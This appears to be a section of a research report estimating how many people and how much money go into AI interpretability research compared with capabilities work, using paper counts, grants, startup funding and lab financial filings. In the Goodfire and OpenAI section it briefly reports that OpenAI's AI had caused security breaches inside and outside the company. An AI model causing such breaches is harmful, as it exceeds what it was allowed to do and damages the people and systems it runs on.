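Using the first two percentages assumes that interpretability authors behave like safety and ethics authors in general. That is doubtful, because someone with one interpretability paper and one fairness paper counts as a repeat author in Roytburg and Miller's data. In a smaller field, a smaller share of authors would have two papers, but there would also be more distinct authors per paper, which partly offsets the effect on the estimate. If, for example, there were four distinct authors per paper and 15 percent of them repeated, the estimate at that step would be about 460 people instead of 540.

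The 85 percent is the share of Silva's safety papers that appeared in 2024 or 2025, which stands in for the share of repeat authors who are still active. The university share comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which divides each paper between institutions by the number of authors at each, so a paper with two university authors and one company author counts as two-thirds academic. Universities produced 438 safety and reliability papers between January 2020 and March 2025 and companies produced 255, which gives a university share of 63 percent. The data seem to come mainly from leading universities and companies, so the academic share across all institutions is probably higher.

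No data support the last assumption. Doctoral students take courses, teach and work on other projects, and professors divide their time among several students and subjects. Some of the 290 people might work only on interpretability, and others might spend a day a week on it. Counting them all as full time would double the estimate.

The estimate of 145 FTE could fall to about 40 or rise to about 360 if several assumptions change together. The low figure uses Roytburg and Miller's finding that only 13 percent of the authors who wrote exclusively about safety had two or more papers, and counts a quarter of each person's time. The high figure assumes that universities account for 84 percent of the authors, which is the share of 2026 safety papers with no link to a known safety organisation or funder, and that repeat authors spend three-quarters of their time on the subject. It also assumes that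 each one-time author is worth 5 percent of a full-time researcher, equivalent to three and a half months' work on one paper over six years. The true figure could be higher still, because Silva's count covers ten conferences and leaves out journals, workshops and the main computer vision conferences.

### People with more than one affiliation

Adding 145 to the central estimate of 137 for labs, startups and nonprofits, then subtracting the 17 people in the Bau and Tegmark groups, who are counted in both, gives about 265 FTE. This is a little more than the "couple of hundred people" Nanda described in July 2025, though he was talking only about mechanistic interpretability.

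Researchers at labs and universities often write papers together, which creates more overlap between the two counts. In the LessWrong post's data, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers, but its staff led only 42 of them. Counting everyone on the other 65 papers as academics would put Google DeepMind's researchers in both totals, while counting everyone as lab staff would leave students who may have done most of the work out of the university total. Dividing papers by affiliation, as in the worked example, is a reasonable compromise for totals but does not identify individuals. One person may also work at two universities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the survey by Sharkey and colleagues, lists one researcher at both King's College London and Imperial College London, so adding up each university's own count would include that person twice.

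### Workshop submissions up to 2026

Conference data for 2026 are still incomplete, but submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop give an early indication of growth. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), by the workshop's chairs, reports 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026. Over 600 people attended the NeurIPS edition, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno), although many people who attend a workshop do not do research on its subject.

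An increase from 143 submissions to 801 in two years would normally mean many more people had joined the field. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers to a growing number of authors. Papers per author rose only modestly from 2022 to 2025, even though many researchers had begun writing with AI tools.

By 2026 the number of papers may have become a less reliable guide to the number of researchers. Arditi and colleagues found that single-author papers rose from 9 percent of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24 percent in 2026 (roughly 200). The share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6 to 19 percent, and one person was first author on six. An AI-text detector flagged more of the writing in both groups than in other papers. The chairs rejected 59 submissions before review for incomprehensible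 abstracts or invented references.

These changes explain only part of the growth. If each repeat first author submitted just two papers, there were about 725 different first authors in 2026 and 138 in 2024, a fivefold increase. Submissions with more than one author also rose almost fivefold, from about 130 to 610. Many more people are therefore submitting papers than in 2024. But AI tools make it easier to write a paper without knowing the subject well, and a first-time author using an AI agent may spend very little time on interpretability. The number of FTE therefore cannot be assumed to have grown fivefold.

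### Training programmes

Programmes such as MATS and ARENA bring new people into the field. MATS pairs trainees with experienced researchers, and ARENA teaches the programming skills that AI safety research requires. Estimating how many interpretability researchers a programme adds requires knowing how many people it trains each year, what share of them study interpretability, and how many still work on it later.

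Counting every trainee would overstate the number of interpretability researchers. Trainees in the summer 2024 MATS programme worked on mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, governance, and scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check. The research phase in Berkeley lasted ten weeks, or about a fifth of a working year, so 30 trainees who spent it on interpretability would add about 6 full-time equivalents that year. Enrolment figures for ARENA miss some of the people who learn from it, because anyone can work through its interpretability tutorials online without enrolling.

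Trainees produce a lot of research, though they may not have permanent jobs in the field. In the LessWrong post's data, MATS led 48 safety papers, more than any other organisation, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The ranking favours MATS because it counts a paper as the programme's even if only the acknowledgements mention it, and it covers all of AI safety, not just interpretability. Some of the MATS authors are university students, so adding MATS trainees to a count of paper authors would count them twice.

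Former trainees are just as easy to count twice. One member of the summer 2024 group co-founded Decode Research, which McAleese's interpretability total already includes at 2 FTE. Retention rates can also overstate how many trainees stay in interpretability, because someone who has moved to evaluations still counts as having stayed in AI safety. It is safer to count people through their employers or papers, and to use the number of trainees who stay to check how fast the field is growing.

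## Estimating what is spent on interpretability

Spending on interpretability is harder to trace than staffing, because researchers publish papers and appear on team pages while companies mostly keep their budgets private. Funders and startups usually announce grants and venture funding, but normally as a lump sum. An analyst has to spread that sum over the years it pays for before comparing it with a year of capabilities spending.

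### Grants

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been one of the main funders of technical AI safety. It gave Redwood Research about $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, both for general support. Conjecture's 2022 list of organisations doing mechanistic interpretability included Redwood, but Redwood also had other research projects, so the grant amounts don't show how much it spent on interpretability. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI about $2.6 million specifically for interpretability research.

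In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals on 21 technical safety topics, several of them about the inner workings of models, and expected to spend roughly $40 million. That figure was planned spending across all 21 topics, so only part of it belongs in an interpretability total.

The clearest government example is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service led by David Bau. The US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern University $9 million for it in 2024. Academics often can't afford the hardware to run a very large model, and companies that sell access to their models rarely let customers see the internal activity. The Fabric runs large open models on its own machines and lets researchers elsewhere read and change that activity. The grant therefore pays for compute as well as staff.

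In December 2023 OpenAI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Interpretability was one of several eligible subjects.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations to reduce large-scale risks, often gives individuals such as students and independent researchers tens of thousands of dollars each. Twenty interpretability grants of $60,000 in a year would total $1.2 million, less than the single EleutherAI grant, although they might support more people.

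The table spreads the larger grants over time. The amounts come from the funders, but most of the grant periods and all of the shares going to interpretability are assumptions.

| Grant | Amount | Period | Interpretability share | Interpretability money per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to Redwood Research, 2021 and 2022 | $20.1 million | Late 2021 to early 2024 | One third | $3.0 million |
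| OpenAI's grants, announced December 2023 | $10 million | 2024 and 2025 | One third | $1.7 million |
| Open Philanthropy to EleutherAI, 2023 | $2.6 million | 2024 and 2025 | All | $1.3 million |
| National Science Foundation to Northeastern, 2024 | $9 million | Five years from 2024 | All | $1.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals | $40 million | 2025 and 2026 | One quarter | $5.0 million |

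On these assumptions, the listed grants provided about $3 million for interpretability in 2022, $5 million in 2024 and $10 million in 2025. The true totals must be higher, because the table omits small grants, several funders and any general university funding that pays for interpretability.

The staff estimate gives a rough idea of how much spending the listed grants leave out. The count from conference papers suggested about 145 FTE at universities in 2025. If each cost between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, including tuition and overheads, academic interpretability would have cost between $15 million and $29 million. The listed grants total less than that, even including the money that went to nonprofits. Departments probably cover much of the difference by paying doctoral students to teach, and general research grants probably cover some of it.

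These two methods count some of the same money. The National Science Foundation's award pays for people in Bau's group, who are already in the staff count. For each organisation, an analyst should therefore use either grants or staff costs, not both.

### Goodfire's funding

Venture capital has brought in larger sums, and most of the visible money has gone to Goodfire. It raised $7 million in August 2024 and announced its next round, of $50 million, on 17 April 2025. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic as a participant. Amodei explained Anthropic's investment by calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

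Less than ten months later, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and Schmidt invested again. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported the same figures on 5 February.

| Date | Funds raised | Total raised so far | Valuation |
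|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | $7 million | |
| April 2025 | $50 million | $57 million | |
| February 2026 | $150 million | $207 million | $1.25 billion |

These figures can be used to estimate an upper limit on Goodfire's yearly spending. Between August 2024 and February 2026 the company had $57 million from investors. If it had spent all of it over those 18 months, that would be $38 million a year. Revenue from customers could push the true figure higher, but startups seldom spend all their money before raising more, so actual spending was probably lower.

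Staff costs give a lower estimate. McAleese estimated that Goodfire had 29 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025. At $500,000 each, they would cost $14.5 million a year, excluding compute. Goodfire therefore probably spent between $15 million and $38 million in 2025.

The February 2026 round should have increased that considerably. Startups commonly raise enough to last two or three years, so $150 million would cover spending of $50 million to $75 million a year. Counting the whole amount in 2026 would overstate that year's spending two or three times and leave nothing to count for 2027.

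The valuation is even less useful as a measure of spending, because it is the price investors put on the whole company, including what they expect it to earn in future. If the $1.25 billion includes the new money, the investors bought 12 percent of Goodfire for $150 million, and the other $1.1 billion is the estimated value of everyone else's shares. Goodfire cannot use that $1.1 billion to pay researchers.

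It is also unclear how much of Goodfire's spending counts as interpretability research. The company sells a platform for inspecting and changing models, and in its February 2026 announcement Goodfire describes two main uses for it. One is designing models, which includes training them with more precise feedback and monitoring them in use. The other is extracting scientific knowledge that people don't have from models. For example, Goodfire studied a model built by the healthcare company Prima Mente and reports finding a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. According to SiliconANGLE, the model relied mainly on the length of certain DNA fragments, which the existing literature had not covered as a way to diagnose the disease.

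Whether the Alzheimer's work counts depends on whether the estimate includes scientific uses of interpretability or only safety. The training work is harder to classify. Goodfire says it used interpretability to halve a language model's hallucinations (false statements the model makes up). That makes the model both more reliable and a better product, so the same dollars could count as both interpretability and capabilities spending. Goodfire says it is starting to put more effort into training, which will make this problem larger.

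Anthropic's investment in Goodfire could also be counted twice, once as Anthropic's interpretability spending and again when Goodfire spends it. It is simpler to count only what Goodfire spends and leave out what its investors put in.

### Goodfire and OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, from November 2026, reports that the talks began that summer, when OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the two companies discussed an acquisition or a partnership, and Altman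 was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI before joining Goodfire.

The sale did not happen. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable another way, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

The reported price shows that a frontier lab was willing to consider paying a great deal for interpretability expertise, which is some evidence that demand for it has risen. But the price is a poor measure of research spending. Most of the $5 billion would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders, and the sale itself would not have added any interpretability researchers. At $50 million to $75 million a year, the same sum would fund the company's work for roughly 67 to 100 years.

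The companies did reach a smaller agreement, under which Goodfire would assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would do this work. Another is Transluce, which McAleese also classed as an interpretability group. The other two, Apollo Research and METR, mainly test what models can do and whether their developers can control them.

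According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the announcement, Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to analyse the insides of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to help align the models. Their findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability.

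The amount of work may be modest. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, which is two FTE-years. If Goodfire did the same, the work would cost about $1 million at $500,000 per FTE-year. Any payment from OpenAI would appear both in its own budget and in Goodfire's revenue, so here too an analyst should count the work only once. The researchers belong to Goodfire if people are counted by employer, but to OpenAI if they are counted by whose models they study.

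### Estimating one lab's budget

The frontier labs probably spend more on interpretability than all of the grants above put together, but outsiders have to build the figure from parts. The calculation is

yearly spending = (interpretability FTE × yearly cost per FTE) + compute.

Anthropic is the best lab for this estimate, because it has published the size of its interpretability team at least once and some information about how it divides its compute. The example below is for 2026.

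**Staff.** The most recent published team size is 17 people, from April 2024. McAleese estimates 40 for 2025, though that may include people doing other safety research. For 2026, a low estimate could use 17, a middle estimate 40, and a high estimate 60, which is 50% more than the middle one.

Frontier labs have advertised base salaries for researchers from about $300,000 to more than $500,000 a year. Employing them costs more, since the labs also provide benefits, offices, support staff and company shares. The shares are hard to value because a grant worth $300,000 on the day an employee joins may be worth several times that two years later, and an analyst could reasonably use either number. The example uses $500,000 per FTE in the low case, $1 million in the middle case and $1.5 million in the high case, which gives staff costs of $8.5 million, $40 million and $90 million.

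Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is a useful guide to how much compute a large interpretability project uses. The team trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders on the company's small open Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that learns to break a model's internal activity into features that people can examine. Google DeepMind reported that the project used about 15 percent as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

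That percentage can be turned into dollars:

1. The model learned from about 8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training it took 6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion, or about 4.3 × 10²³ operations.
2. Fifteen percent of that is about 6.5 × 10²² operations.
3. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If it manages 35 percent of that in practice, it does about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so the project would need roughly 50,000 chip-hours.
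4. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, this comes to about $130,000.

Google used its own chips, so this is a replacement cost, not the amount charged to the project's budget. It is surprisingly low, at about a quarter of one researcher's yearly cost in the low estimate.

Storage may have cost more than training. To train the autoencoders, the team ran the Gemma models on a lot of text and saved about 20 pebibytes of their internal activity. At a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that for one month would cost about $450,000. Gemma Scope 2, which followed in December 2025 and covered the larger Gemma 3 models, involved storing about 110 petabytes, which would cost about $2.2 million for a month at the same price. If training costs grew in proportion to storage, they would add about $650,000, for a total of roughly $3 million.

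These figures cover only the work that went into the releases. Researchers usually try many versions of a method, and including the discarded experiments could make the total cost several times higher. The models are also small. If every parameter is used in the calculation, a model with a trillion parameters costs more than 100 times as much to run on the same text as one with 9 billion. Interpretability researchers are now working on trillion-parameter models, and in February 2026 Goodfire published a post on collecting the internal activity of one.

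The other approach starts with all of a lab's research compute and works down. Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute allocation in its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-led research and development took about 12 percent in the same week.

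The 6 percent covers all safety work, so interpretability's share should be smaller. It may not be a strict upper limit, because an experiment that used interpretability to improve a product might be counted in another category. The figure also covers only eight days, so a large training run starting or finishing in that time could change every percentage even if the safety teams' work stayed the same.

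Arb Research listed 13 safety-related teams at Anthropic. If each used the same amount of compute, interpretability would get a thirteenth of the 6 percent, or about 0.46 percent of research compute. If interpretability used a fifth of the safety compute, it would get 1.2 percent. For every $1 billion Anthropic spends on research compute, these shares come to $4.6 million and $12 million.

The example assumes that Anthropic spends $10 billion a year on research compute, which is a round number chosen for the calculation, not a disclosed figure. The low case instead assumes that the team's compute for the year costs the same as one project the size of Gemma Scope 2.

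| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability staff | 17 FTE | 40 FTE | 60 FTE |
| Cost per FTE | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Staff cost | $8.5 million | $40 million | $90 million |
| Compute | $3 million | $46 million | $120 million |
| Estimated yearly total | about $12 million | about $86 million | $210 million |

The high total is about 18 times the low one. Compute accounts for more of the gap than staff numbers and pay do, since compute differs by a factor of 40 and staff costs by a factor of 11. The low case assumes about $176,000 of compute per researcher a year, and the high case assumes $2 million. The low case is probably too low for 2026, because it assumes that the team has not grown in two years, although Anthropic was still recruiting. It also does not allow for failed experiments or for work on Anthropic's largest models.

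The middle and high cases depend heavily on the assumed $10 billion for Anthropic's total compute. If the real figure is $5 billion, they fall to about $63 million and $150 million. If it is $20 billion, they rise to about $132 million and $330 million. Better information about that figure would narrow the range more than a better headcount would.

The same method works for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but less reliably, because the staff figure would come from taking an outsider's estimate of safety staff and guessing what share of them work on interpretability.

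### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Labs sometimes promise resources in advance, but these promises are not a reliable way to fill the gaps in these estimates. OpenAI made the best-known one in July 2023, when it created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Interpretability was part of the team's programme. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by that point, to be used over four years.

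Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024) reported in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent.

The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The team could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but managers routinely refused. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman, who then returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous,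 partly because they feared losing their equity, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Leike's statement, however, supports their account.

According to Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026 found that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

It is difficult to say exactly how far this fell short, because the pledge had no agreed unit. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent or when the compute would arrive. The source gave three possible schedules. If the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is 100 units, they look like this:

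| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The first schedule makes sense if "compute" means a set of chips, a fifth of which the team could use for four years. The other two make sense if it means a fixed amount of processing. The first schedule required 20 units in the team's first year, and the last required 2. If the reported 1 to 2 percent uses the same base as the pledge, the team got 5 to 10 percent of what the first schedule required, 20 to 40 percent of what the even one required, and possibly all of what the last one required. The last schedule also required OpenAI to give the team most of the promised compute in the fourth year, but OpenAI disbanded the team before then.

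Even if kept in full, the pledge might have been a small share of OpenAI's total compute. The 20 percent applied to what the company had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as OpenAI bought more. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, it would use 1,500 over four years. Twenty units in total would be 1.3 percent of that, and 20 units a year would be 5.3 percent.

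An analyst who recorded the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's compute would therefore have overstated the team's share by 10 to 20 times, going by the *New Yorker*'s figures. Counting all of it as interpretability would have made the error larger. The team's research included a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, which concerns supervision rather than the models' internals. A spending total should include promised compute only once there is evidence that researchers used it.

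Another 20 percent figure from OpenAI is easy to confuse with the pledge. In August 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and that its new safety monitoring increased compute use by about 20 percent. This extra compute is used to watch models at work. The monitoring could include tools that came out of interpretability research, but the compute does not go to that research. The percentage also has a different base from the pledge, because it is measured against all other work. If monitoring adds 20 units to every 100 units of other work, it takes up 20 of the 120 units, or 16.7 percent.

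Anthropic's 6 percent is better evidence than the 2023 pledge because it describes compute already used, though it is still self-reported. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, and that the evaluators will monitor measurements like this one. If the evaluators publish a full year's breakdown of safety compute by team, a measured share could replace the assumed thirteenth or fifth in the estimate above.

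## Measuring the staff and spending that go into capabilities

The labs do not publish capabilities budgets either. Much larger totals are available for staff, computing and overall costs, but these include a lot besides capabilities work. An analyst has to choose one of these totals as the denominator of the input ratio, then decide how much to subtract.

### Four possible denominators

The broadest measure of a single company's spending is its total cost, which includes the pay of salespeople and lawyers and, above all, the cost of serving customers. When someone asks a model to summarise a contract, the company pays for the chips and electricity used to produce the answer, but this doesn't make the model more capable. AI companies call this kind of computing inference.

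Research and development (R&D) expense is the figure in a company's accounts that comes closest to spending on capabilities, but it also includes safety research, such as the salaries of interpretability researchers. Dividing interpretability spending by total R&D therefore counts interpretability in both the numerator and the denominator. If a lab spends $100 million on R&D, with $2 million going to interpretability and $6 million to other safety work, interpretability is 2 percent of R&D and 2.2 percent of the $92 million that remains for capabilities. Subtracting safety research changes the ratio little as long as safety is a small part of R&D.

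Training compute is a narrower measure of capabilities spending. People often quote the cost of the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that these runs used less than half of R&D compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest went on earlier steps, such as experiments at various scales. The cost of a final run also excludes researchers' pay, so using it as the denominator makes interpretability's relative share look larger than it is.

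The broadest measure is the whole industry's investment in data centres. It reflects how fast the industry is building computing capacity, but most of that capacity is for other companies and other uses.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

The best public figures for a frontier lab come from Anthropic, which filed a prospectus, called Form S-1, on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. American companies have to set out their finances in this document and update it before the sale. One of Anthropic's updates, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 17 November.

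Most of the figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The operating loss for 2025 comes from Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post about the filing. The last row adds the operating loss to revenue.

| Anthropic, January to June | 2025 | 2026 |
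|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.163 billion | $16.286 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $2.334 billion | $8.945 billion |
| Personnel expense | about $0.54 billion | $3.152 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.693 billion |
| Total operating cost | about $3.3 billion | about $17.0 billion |

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that reflected a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. That rise involved no spending, so the operating figures are a better measure of what the company spent.

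The compute expense covers customers' use of the models as well as research. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes it as the cost of the data-centre capacity that runs Anthropic's models. The company also divides its revenue by this expense to calculate what it calls "compute efficiency", which was about 2 in the second quarter of 2026, on $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute costs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it needs compute to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" its models. The full $8.945 billion should therefore not be counted as capabilities spending.

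Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, up 135 percent from a year earlier, and $9.7 billion on developing future models. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs, but the company's entire compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion is more likely Anthropic's whole R&D expense, including the pay of researchers and engineers.

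### Separating research from customers

These figures allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's R&D compute. If the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers was all compute, and Anthropic used the rest of its compute for R&D, then R&D took about $6.5 billion, or 73 percent, of the company's compute in the first half of 2026. The other $3.2 billion of R&D expense would have gone to staff, data and other research costs.

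The estimate could be too low or too high. Serving customers involves some costs other than compute, such as customer support, and allowing for them would raise the R&D figure. But Anthropic may record some compute under sales or administration, for example if it treats free use of its chatbot as a marketing cost, which would lower the figure.

The same method works for the previous year. The cost of serving customers rose 135 percent to $2.4 billion, so it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Subtracting that from total compute spending of $2.334 billion leaves about $1.3 billion for R&D, or 56 percent of compute. On these estimates, Anthropic's spending on R&D compute grew fivefold in a year, while its total compute spending grew 3.8-fold.

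An estimate that Epoch AI made before the prospectus existed gives some support to these shares. Epoch AI used reporting by The Information to divide Anthropic's full-year 2025 costs into $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and other costs. R&D therefore took 60 percent of compute spending, which falls between the two half-year estimates. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative, since it had only second-hand reports of the accounts.

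The table lists the possible denominators for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The last row is based on the assumption that Anthropic, like the companies Epoch AI studied, uses less than half of its R&D compute for final training runs.

| Denominator | Amount | What is wrong with it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operating cost | $17.0 billion | Includes customers, sales, administration and safety | Disclosed |
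| R&D expense | $9.7 billion | Includes safety research | Reported |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | Includes customers and safety, omits staff | Disclosed |
| R&D compute | about $6.5 billion | Includes safety, omits staff | Estimated |
| Final training runs | under $3.3 billion | Omits experiments and staff | Estimated |

The largest figure is more than five times the smallest, so the choice of denominator alone could change an input ratio fivefold.

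R&D expense is the best choice for a spending ratio because it covers both staff and compute and leaves out most of the cost of serving customers, but safety spending has to be subtracted from it. Anthropic's safety work used about 6 percent of its R&D compute in the July week that the company measured. Subtracting 6 percent from the full $9.7 billion of R&D expense leaves about $9.1 billion for capabilities work in six months. Safety's share of staff could well differ from its share of compute, but even a 15 percent deduction would leave $8.2 billion.

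Doubling $9.1 billion gives a little over $18 billion for 2026. This is probably too low, because Anthropic's costs rose sharply after June. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter on revenue of $17.0 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the same revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the loss to extra capacity that Anthropic obtained through short-term deals. If the extra capacity went mainly to customers, R&D spending will have risen less than total compute spending.

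The earlier estimate of Anthropic's interpretability budget assumed $10 billion a year of research compute. At the first-half rate of $13 billion a year, the middle estimate rises from about $86 million to about $100 million.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained and reported its audited accounts for 2025, which the *Financial Times* then verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as about $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. About half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing power. As at Anthropic, changes in the value of financing made the net loss much larger than the operating loss, at $60.4 billion.

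Those figures do not separate R&D from other costs, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) can be used to estimate part of the R&D spending. Epoch AI concluded from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and that R&D had a larger share in 2024. It also notes that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That puts the 2025 budget at about $17 billion, which is also half of $34 billion. The match is encouraging but not exact, since OpenAI also rents computing power from other suppliers, and some of its payments to Microsoft may be for something else.

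Half of $17 billion gives OpenAI about $8.5 billion of R&D compute in 2025, a quarter of its $34 billion total costs. Interpretability's share would therefore look four times smaller when compared with total costs than with R&D compute. The right figure for capabilities spending is between the two, because it should also include researchers' pay.

MiniMax and Z.ai provide firmer evidence of how R&D compute compares with total costs. Both companies went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, which Epoch AI used for the same breakdown.

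| Company | Period | Total costs | R&D compute | R&D compute as a share of total costs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | $34 billion | $8.5 billion | 25% | Estimated |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $9.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 42% | Estimated |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $6.5 billion | 38% | Estimated |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $314 million | $142 million | 45% | Disclosed |
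| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $312 million | $183 million | 59% | Disclosed |

Z.ai has the highest share and the lowest revenue, at $27 million for the half-year, and it spent only $9 million on inference. OpenAI serves a very large number of users. An estimate that applies one company's percentage to another could therefore be off by a factor of two or more, and a company's own percentage can change as it gains customers.

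### Google DeepMind and the limits of compute estimates

Google DeepMind's spending is harder to estimate because it is part of Google, which runs its own data centres and also uses them for search, advertising, cloud customers and other purposes. Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity are the best substitute for financial accounts. They express each lab's capacity as the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would have the same computing power. The estimates for the end of December 2025 are as follows.

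| Lab | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between the lab and the rest of the company. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch often has to estimate this from the developers' electricity use or spending. Epoch then expresses each type of chip as a number of H100s, based on how many operations the chip can perform. For example, one of Google's seventh-generation chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

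A comparison with OpenAI suggests that Google DeepMind's compute cost very roughly $15 billion in 2025, with a range of about $10 billion to $25 billion. This assumes that both labs paid the same for a given amount of computing power and that their capacity grew in a similar way during the year. Google designs its own chips and probably pays less for them, so the true cost may be towards the lower end. All of these figures include compute used to serve users, and there is no split between research and inference for Google DeepMind comparable to the one for OpenAI.

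### Industry investment, commitments and funds raised

The figures for the whole industry are much larger. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected 2026 AI investment by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion the previous quarter, and gave a figure of over $1 trillion for 2027.

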